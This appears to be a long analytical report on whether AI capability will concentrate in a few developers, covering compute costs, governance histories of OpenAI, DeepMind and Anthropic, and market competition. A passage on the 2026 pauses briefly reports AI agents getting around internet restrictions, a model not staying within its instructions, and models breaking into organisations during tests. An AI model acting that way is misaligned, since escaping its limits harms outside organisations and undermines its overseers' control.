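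Staying a year behind the leader always costs a fifteenth of what the leader pays, but that cost still grows fivefold every year. By year 3, only a very rich organisation could afford even to stay a year behind. Cheaper chips would lower every amount after year 0 without changing the ratio, since leader and follower would both benefit.

The same reasoning gives the cost of staying four months behind the leader, as the open models are. In four months, compute grows by a factor of 5^(1/3) and efficiency by a factor of 3^(1/3), so the follower pays 1/15^(1/3), or about 41 per cent, of the leader's cost. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year instead of threefold, the follower would pay 15 per cent.

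Real followers seem to pay less. At their 2025 rates, Z.ai spent about $366 million a year on compute for research and training and MiniMax about $190 million, or 9 and 5 per cent of Anthropic's $4.1 billion. The comparison is rough, because the sums cover whole research programmes and the companies may not have been exactly four months behind. But it suggests that followers gain a lot from other people's work, through published research, distillation or both. Keeping fairly close to the frontier in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is a more realistic price of entry than DeepSeek's figure.

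### How long the barrier would last

For step 1, the most important quantity may be the time between the first general AI and the point at which many others can afford one. Suppose the first costs $50 billion and dozens of organisations could raise $500 million. The cost would have to fall a hundredfold, which would take just over four years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or a little over 13 months if it improves sixtyfold a year. How long the first owners would have general AI to themselves therefore depends on the disputed rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, although a developer might use even one year to pull further ahead.

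An experiment could narrow the range of estimates. A well-funded laboratory could train a model to match one from a year earlier without using any stronger model's outputs, and publish all the compute it used, including failed attempts. If the new model needed close to 3 times less compute than the old one, most of the larger estimates would reflect distillation and training aimed at tests, and leaders could slow their followers by restricting access to their models. If it needed close to 60 times less, such restrictions would do little to slow them.

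The lag between open models and the frontier also indicates how strong the cost barrier is. If open models are still four months behind after the frontier has become 25 times more expensive, the barrier is weak, provided their developers' budgets have not grown by as much. If the lag grew to a year or two, that would mean the barrier was getting stronger. The slight widening since October 2025 is too small to be much evidence of that.

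The frontier's growth may also slow. The total computing power of new AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the annual growth in compute spending at a factor of 3 for OpenAI and 4 for Anthropic. The leaders can outgrow the supply only by taking a larger share of it, which they cannot do indefinitely. If frontier training compute then grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year, staying a year behind would still cost a good deal less than leading, but the follower's bill would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 5. More organisations could keep up, unless the leaders had already bought the chips those organisations needed.

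## What happened to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as they grew

The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all said at the start that they wanted to build general AI for everyone's benefit, and each company soon needed far more money than it had. If step 2 of the argument about concentrated capacity is right, the companies' aims should have narrowed as they grew.

A change of policy is not always goal drift, because people who keep the same goal should still change their methods when they learn something. Five questions help to tell the two apart:

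- What had the organisation committed itself to in writing?
- What made the commitment hard to keep?
- What changed?
- Who decided?
- Was the reason new evidence, or a need for money or a place at the frontier?

The same fact can give a laboratory both an intellectual and a financial reason to change course. A laboratory that discovers general AI will cost billions has learned something about the world, and it also now needs investors. Its stated reasons may also be untrue, so what it gave up by making a decision is usually better evidence of its motives than its explanation.

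### OpenAI's founding promises

In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Seven months earlier, Sam Altman had written to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should build it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The founders therefore cared about competing with rivals from the beginning, so later talk of rivals is not by itself a sign that OpenAI drifted from its original aims.

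OpenAI's founders were also less committed to openness than the company's name suggested. In a 2016 email quoted by Fortune (2024), Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told his co-founders that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they came closer to building AI. Musk agreed. Sutskever added that sharing research was still useful for recruitment. When OpenAI later stopped publishing its strongest models, it was following a plan its leaders had made privately in the first months.

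Money was a bigger problem. The founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but according to OpenAI, the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. Early in 2017, while training an AI to play the video game Dota, the staff found they needed much more computing than they had expected. Emails on OpenAI's website show that in July, Sutskever thought they could build general AI with less than $10 billion of hardware. The donations came to little more than 1 per cent of $10 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone.

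The founders then discussed setting up a company and quarrelled over who would control it. In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to "make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (*OpenAI Email Archives*). They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

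These emails support the strongest worries about power grabs. Less than two years after OpenAI launched, before it had a product or an outside investor, its founders feared that one of them would take control. They also prevented it, since the talks failed and Musk left the board in February 2018.

### The Charter and the capped-profit company

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised not to help anyone concentrate power unduly. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building general AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise is unusually generous, but OpenAI decides which rivals share its values and how close they are, so outsiders would find it hard to show that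 OpenAI had broken it.

The legal structure changed twice after that:

| Period | Structure | What investors can earn | Who appoints the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Non-profit | Nothing | The non-profit's own directors |
| 2019–2025 | Company owned partly by investors, under the non-profit | At most 100 times their money for the first investors, and less for later ones | The non-profit's own directors |
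| Since October 2025 | Public benefit corporation | No limit | The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation |

OpenAI said openly in 2019 that it made the first change because it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. The change looks more like one of method than of purpose, because OpenAI did need the money, the non-profit kept control, and any profit above the investors' caps would go to the non-profit. But it left OpenAI dependent on one supplier, Microsoft, which had committed billions more by January 2023.

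### The board crisis of November 2023

The non-profit's directors used their main power, to dismiss the chief executive, only once. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

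This episode does not show that Altman or the staff had abandoned the mission. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board, concluded that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety. Many employees may have believed that the company would serve humanity better under Altman, especially as the directors would not explain their decision. But employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and they would have lost a lot of money if the company had collapsed. Whatever the employees' motives, the directors could not use their legal control once both the staff and the main supplier of computing power opposed them.

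OpenAI more clearly failed to keep a promise about safety research. In July 2023, it said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to its 20 per cent. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups without offering new evidence that the work needed less computing power. Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict this outcome for work that brings in no revenue.

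### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. OpenAI's non-profit would have lost control of the company. OpenAI said that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. Investors had leverage because the Japanese firm SoftBank could cut a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

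OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who protect charitable assets in their states, before it could restructure. After talks with them, it announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, the non-profit Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent.

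Whether the public lost by this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Let *V* be the total that OpenAI eventually pays to all its owners, and *C* the total of the investors' caps. In a simplified version of the old structure, the non-profit received whatever was left above the caps:

old share = V − C, or nothing if V is below C

new share = 0.26 × V

If the caps add up to $1 trillion, an invented figure, the results are:

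| Total paid to owners | Non-profit under the old structure | Foundation with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation gains if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, but loses heavily if general AI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history, which is the case the cap was meant for. That loss would be smaller than the table shows, because the table leaves out a warrant that entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

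The attorneys general obtained some protections in return. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation appoints the directors and can remove them, and one of its committees can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance. But the boards of the Foundation and the company began with almost the same members, who would mostly be supervising themselves.

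OpenAI's mission statement also became shorter. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the version on the tax form for 2024 no longer contained the word "safely", and he linked the omission to OpenAI's change into a more commercial business. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the forms year by year and shows that the phrase about not needing a financial return was also removed. Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentioned it. The Delaware condition partly addresses his concern, since it binds the directors more firmly than the mission statement on the tax form did.

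Judged by the five questions, the restructuring is fairly good evidence for step 2. OpenAI gave up the cap because it needed capital, and it would also have given up the non-profit's control if state officials had not blocked it.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had broken its promise to remain a charity. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring, and award a sum reported as either $134 billion or $150 billion. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, rejected the claims after deliberating for less than two hours.

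The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The judge accepted the verdict at once, and Musk said he would appeal. He complained that nobody had ruled on whether OpenAI had enriched itself at the charity's expense. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the verdict form supports him on this narrow point.

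OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, and that Musk had himself proposed a for-profit company if he could control it. The second argument damages Musk's credibility but isn't a defense against the public's complaint, because a charity's purpose belongs to its beneficiaries, and a donor can't release the charity from that purpose by having once suggested abandoning it. The attorneys general could have brought that complaint, but they negotiated conditions instead.

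### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's founders tried to set conditions before selling the company. When Google bought the London company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, it agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google never revealed who sat on the board. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that the founders had also signed an agreement giving this board control of any general AI that DeepMind built.

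The founders then spent years asking for more independence. They wanted a legal structure like those non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, DeepMind's leaders told staff in April 2021 that the talks had failed. Google's executives would oversee the work instead. The founders had little bargaining power, since DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 and Google's parent company had written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year.

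This can happen without any founder changing his mind. DeepMind's leaders spent seven years asking for outside control of general AI, and Google refused. DeepMind is the clearest of the three cases of dependence on a funder, and it shows that a promise made during a sale offers little protection if only the buyer can enforce it.

In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a project to analyse military drone footage, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by saying that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

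This reason partly reflects Google's position, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's progress in AI could lead an honest person to think differently about weapons. The form of the change counts against Google. The company replaced a specific refusal with a general promise that the benefits of its work should substantially exceed the risks, and outsiders can't easily tell when it breaks a promise like that.

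DeepMind has also given away some of its most valuable work. In 2022 it published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science, free for anyone to use. A company interested only in revenue would have sold access. Still, DeepMind gave up less than it first appears, because the release brought prestige and Google's parent company kept a separate business that uses related methods to find drugs.

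### Anthropic, the Gulf and the promise to pause

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and set up a public benefit corporation, which gained a reputation for caution. In 2024 it refused to let Saudi Arabia buy some of its shares. A year later, Dario Amodei told staff in a memo, which *Wired* obtained, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was "not thrilled about it", but that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

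No written commitment forbade Anthropic from taking money from Gulf states, and Amodei wanted investors who would have no influence over the company. His reasoning is the best example so far of "we must lead in order to be safe", because he stated the objection himself and decided that the need for capital outweighed it. Qatar's state fund invested in September 2025, and an Abu Dhabi fund in February 2026.

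In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. It removed that promise in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead committed to publishing a plan for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models.

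Anthropic's leaders argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. They also said that governments had done less than they had hoped, and that tests of dangerous abilities had proved harder to interpret than expected. Some of this was new evidence, since in 2023 they could reasonably hope that a strict policy would persuade rivals to adopt the same one, and by 2026 they knew it had not.

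Even so, this looks like goal displacement, because Anthropic dropped the promise that most threatened its position just as its models were becoming strong enough for the promise to matter. Its own management proposed the change and its board approved it. Under the new condition, Anthropic also no longer has to pause when a rival is close behind, which is when a pause would be most useful. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes the greatest risks at that point.

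OpenAI had already made a milder change. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework has allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk will not rise much.

### The dispute with the Department of War

In the same week as the new policy, Anthropic kept a different promise. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, which demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label the company a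 risk to the military's supply chain. Hegseth sanctioned the company under two separate laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

Anthropic sued. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

This is better evidence than any mission statement, because Anthropic had named both limits in advance and kept to them when a powerful customer threatened it. The contract was small for a company that took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but the label could have driven away every business that also sold to the military. That did not happen, and Anthropic's revenue for those months was 13 times what it had been a year before, but nobody at the company could have counted on this outcome in February.

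The refusal shows independence from a government, though, and investors had no clear reason to oppose it. It also did little to limit what the government could do. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours, saying its contract contained similar limits. In April, Field and O'Brien (2026, *Anthropic*) cited an Axios report that, despite the label, the National Security Agency was among about 40 organisations with access to Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model.

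### The Trust and the share sale

Anthropic's main protection against its investors is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the directors it elects could.

The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a director it cannot choose alone. The Trust freely chooses three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect three others, and in that election the seven founders together cast 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single share. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance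 Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. If the Trust and the founders disagreed, each could therefore count on three votes, and the seventh would belong to someone both had accepted. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

The structure protects Anthropic well from outside shareholders, which may be enough if the danger is an impatient investor. It protects Anthropic poorly from its own founders, and would not help much if they came to value the lead for its own sake.

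Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Amodei promised that day to pace the training and release of AI systems for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

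Anthropic's prospectus gives a more cautious account. In thezvi's reading, the company will let in outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. It also tells investors, in his reading, that it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company also warns that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price.

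Creditors may matter more than shareholders. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the sale, and could afford a pause of several months. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because most of the bills would still come due whatever the trustees or founders decided.

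Employees also have more at stake now. Most could sell up to a tenth of their shares from the first day. OpenAI's 2023 crisis showed how much staff can do to reverse a board's decision, and Anthropic's staff are now far richer than OpenAI's were then.

### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence against drift at OpenAI is that it stopped valuable work. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the "Critical" level of danger in cybersecurity, and it halted internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI had defined that level years earlier in its Preparedness Framework. The halt was short. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, with its most dangerous abilities restricted.

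Other pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After another agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused all training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

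These decisions had a downside. In October, thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model again, with OpenAI's next models still to come. A company that cared only about its lead would probably have found a reason to continue.

But both companies had also just suffered embarrassing and possibly illegal break-ins, and OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry. A purely selfish company might also have paused, both to limit its liability and because a model that ignores its instructions is a poor product. A pause would be stronger evidence of unselfish motives if the danger were mainly to outsiders, no scandal had forced the company to act, and a rival were about to overtake it. Nothing either company did in 2026 meets all three conditions, although OpenAI's decision of 7 August comes fairly close.

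### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He left two months before he would have received any shares (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

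Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to the fuller text in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*. He thought the safety work was too weak for the pressure it had to withstand, though he did not call it a sham, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

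Neither company immediately answered requests for comment, according to the Associated Press report carried in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in reply that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic, despite its efforts, still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, gave a figure of 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

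Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down, and Altman agreed with him. Neither presented this as an answer to Coxon, but it is the nearest thing to one. They accepted Coxon's description of the race but rejected his conclusion that a responsible person should leave it.

Coxon's account is valuable evidence because he worked at both companies and gave up money to speak. However, he saw how models were trained but had no part in the board's decisions, and he is one person out of thousands. The *Wall Street Journal* described him as one of the first people to leave Anthropic over the risks of AI, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Global News reported that Mrinank Sharma, another Anthropic researcher, had resigned in February with a warning that the "world is in peril",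 but that he blamed several crises.

In July, more than 1,100 current employees of frontier companies, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The letter is easier to explain if competition is keeping the companies from slowing down than if their goals have changed. If they never slow down, though, the result for the public may be much the same either way.

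### A fairer comparison

Three cases are too few to establish how often such organisations drift from their purpose. Even if we counted all three companies as having drifted, which would be harsh on Anthropic, we could not rule out that most such organisations keep their purpose. If the true rate of drift were 37 per cent, all three would still drift about one time in twenty, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05.

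The histories of these three companies are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared DeepMind, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Google owns DeepMind and a large part of Anthropic. All three also reached the frontier, so they are not evidence about organisations that kept strict promises and ran out of money. The histories can still show how particular promises failed, and they are unusually well documented. Emails, contracts and prospectuses record who wanted what, often years before anyone expected the public to read them.

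Several other organisations belong in a fair comparison group. Inflection AI was a public benefit corporation until Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped that status by May 2024. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers that became a non-profit, stopped trying to match the largest models. The Allen Institute for AI has stayed a non-profit and publishes its models and training data, but its models are well behind the frontier. These examples suggest that an organisation can keep its purpose more easily if it doesn't try to build frontier models, but testing this would require collecting the remaining cases.

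The study would also need to include companies that never claimed a special mission. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses, Meta opened its models to the US armed forces, and Google dropped its weapons pledge. Meta had made no founding promise about AI. If companies with and without a mission all moved in the same direction at the same time, a change in politics or the market explains more of the shift than anything that happened inside OpenAI or Google.

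Researchers should record companies' promises when they are made, because people remember broken promises better than kept ones. Anthropic's stock market listing is a good place to start. Amodei's pledge to take as long as safety requires is now on record alongside the company's bills for the coming year. His co-founders have enough votes to keep the pledge, so it will be hard to blame the shareholders if Anthropic breaks it.

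## Whether one developer is likely to pull ahead of the rest

Amodei's promise to take as long as safety requires would be much easier to keep if no rival were close behind Anthropic. But a developer without close rivals would face fewer limits on what it could do with its AI. For the past two years, the leading developers have mostly stayed within a few months of one another. Economists disagree about whether the market will keep them that close, and AI that speeds up AI research could let one pull ahead regardless.

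### Why the market might support only a few developers

A large AI model costs a lot to create and much less to use again. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost into training the model, adapting it to a particular use, and answering each request. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers must recover $100 from each, while a company with a billion customers must recover only $10. The same model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, so a developer can spread the cost over many industries.

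Serving users costs more than copying ordinary software, though. It took 28 per cent of Anthropic's spending in 2025, so a large developer has less of an advantage over a small one than these figures imply.

Rising training costs also reduce the number of companies that a market can support. Suppose customers pay developers $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $15 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support four developers. Training costs have recently grown 3.5-fold each year. If the cost of staying at the frontier grows that much while the $60 billion doubles, the market can support only two.

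Korinek and Vipra could not tell in 2024 whether costs or revenue would rise faster. Revenue has risen faster at Anthropic. It was 13 times higher in the first nine months of 2026 than a year before, while spending on compute in the first half grew nearly fourfold. But Anthropic may have taken some of that revenue from competitors, so this growth doesn't show that the whole market has room for more developers.

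Latecomers also have trouble getting chips, data and researchers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024. In the United States, 79 per cent of news sites had blocked OpenAI's software from collecting their text, which hurts a company that has yet to gather its training data more than one that started early. Good researchers want to work where they will have the most chips, so a new company has to pay them extra to leave a leading one.

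Korinek and Vipra compare this market with the early years of online platforms. Many platforms competed fiercely and lost money for years, until one or a few survivors took over and earned monopoly profits. Fierce competition today is therefore poor evidence that the market will be competitive in ten years.

But a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up, whereas people join a social network because their friends use it. Developers can use customers' conversations to improve their models, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider this the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that a lagging company can even benefit if each additional piece of data adds much less than the last.

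### Ties to cloud and chip companies

A company is vertically integrated if it controls its suppliers or its route to customers. Google designs its own AI chips, trains its models on data from YouTube, and puts them into Gmail. Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, which was developing its own models, could use its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider to stifle OpenAI. They also noted that integration can lower prices, because each separate company in a supply chain adds its own profit margin.

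These ties have grown. In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that large cloud companies and chip makers had invested more than $100 billion in AI laboratories and smaller cloud companies. He called these sums small for the investors but critical for the recipients, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*.

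So far this money has probably increased competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic could not have challenged Google without it. That could reverse if investors lost confidence. Google could continue to pay for AI from its other businesses, but a developer that relied on new investment might have to sell itself or stop developing frontier models. Barr said that companies with weaker credit already paid much more for capital.

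### Furman, Smith and Barr

Korinek and Vipra had to revise their account within about a year. When they wrote the first version of their paper, in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place on a popular ranking 17 months after he founded it. They took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

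That ranking relies on users, who compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. If the models' scores differ by Δ, the chance that users prefer the higher-ranked model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In November 2024, the leading model was 54 points ahead of the fourth, which means users would have preferred its answer to the fourth model's only about 58 per cent of the time. Spending was far less even. At the end of 2023, products based on OpenAI's models accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Google's for 7 per cent.

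Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argued in the *New York Times* in early 2026 that the frontier had become fiercely competitive. His main evidence, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), was that users switch easily between models, so companies have had to pass improvements on to customers. OpenAI's basic subscription still cost $20 a month after three years, although the product had become much better. The price of text from a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens since late 2022, or about 70 per cent a year. Staff also moved freely between companies.

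These facts show that customers were getting a good deal, but low prices may also drive the weaker companies out. Furman himself considered the developers' profits uncertain, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn’t have been more wrong*.

In December 2025, the economics blogger Noah Smith wondered whether AI would become an important business with low profits, like airlines. By April 2026 he was less sure that profits would be low. In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, he wrote that AI agents that write software had started to earn enormous sums, and that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to dominate the business. Meta and xAI, which had recently been at or near the frontier, seemed unable to keep up.

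Smith also gave a reason customers might keep paying for the best model. Someone who wants a summary of a document can use last year's model, but a bank and the hackers attacking it each need a model at least as good as the other's, so neither can save money by using a weaker one. He expected the same in financial trading, lawsuits and fraud prevention.

This is a good reason to expect high profits for whoever leads, and it is supported by the fact that open models were six to seven months behind on cyber abilities in October. It is a weaker reason to expect only one leader, because a bank that needs the best defence it can buy will change supplier if another company produces a better model. Smith accepted that Google and the Chinese developers might still catch up if progress slowed.

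In a speech at Yale on 12 November, Fed Governor Barr said that if a few AI companies dominate, their owners and managers will become much richer, while small businesses lose ground to large ones that can afford the best systems. But The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* quotes him as saying that "vigorous competition among the AI firms" had so far kept access fairly broad. He thought smaller businesses could do much of what they needed with less advanced models.

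Barr was speaking for himself and said he was not making a prediction, according to Infobae's *Un gobernador de la Reserva Federal pidió prepararse para graves trastornos* (2026). He reported that workers' share of American national income had fallen to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. The share had been between 60 and 65 per cent from the end of the Second World War until 2001. The decline was especially steep in the past year, but it began two decades before today's AI, so it is weak evidence on whether AI companies are already taking income from workers.

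### How long each leader has lasted

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead was a little over three months, held by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model stayed in front for about seven weeks.

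The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so seven weeks of progress amounts to about two points. Some leads have been even smaller. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it scored 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160, according to ProPakistani. Epoch gives a margin of error for each score, and a one-point difference may mean nothing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September, and by October thezvi thought Anthropic was ahead again.

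This record makes a lasting lead look unlikely, but it may understate companies' leads. It tracks models rather than companies, so a company that replaced its own best model may have led for longer than seven weeks. It also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a company that uses a better model internally for several months before releasing it has a larger lead than the index shows.

Countries' positions have been much more stable. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

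### How faster research would change a lead

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Researchers call a very fast version of this an intelligence explosion. Korinek and Vipra expect a laboratory with better internal models to make faster progress on its next model, which would then help it build the one after that. Its lead could keep growing unless each further improvement became too much harder to find.

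Cotra points out that one developer's lead over another can be measured in time or in how much more its AI can do. When progress is slow, a lead of a few months makes little difference to what the AI can do. She thinks that once AI matches human researchers at AI research and greatly speeds up the work, the same lead could leave the leader with vastly more powerful systems than anyone else.

Suppose two developers are three months apart. At 15 points a year, the leader is 15/4 = 3.75 points ahead. If the leader's progress then runs L times faster than normal for three months and the follower's F times faster, the gap at the end is

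3.75 × (1 + L − F)

| Leader's speed (L) | Follower's speed (F) | Gap after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 3.75 points |
| 2 times normal | Normal | 7.5 points |
| 10 times normal | Normal | 37.5 points |
| 10 times normal | 5 times normal | 22.5 points |
| 10 times normal | 9 times normal | 7.5 points |

A lead of 37.5 points is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4 (125.8) and GPT-6 Astra (167), which came out three and a half years apart. If the follower then automated its own research and moved as fast as the leader, it would still be three months and 37.5 points behind.

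The gap depends as much on the follower's speed as on the leader's. If the leader sells its best research systems to everyone, its rivals speed up too and the gap hardly grows. The large gaps appear only if the leader keeps those systems to itself or gets much more out of them than its rivals do. The index may also become a poor guide far above today's scores, because nobody has tested what a difference of 37.5 points would mean there.

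### What would narrow the gap

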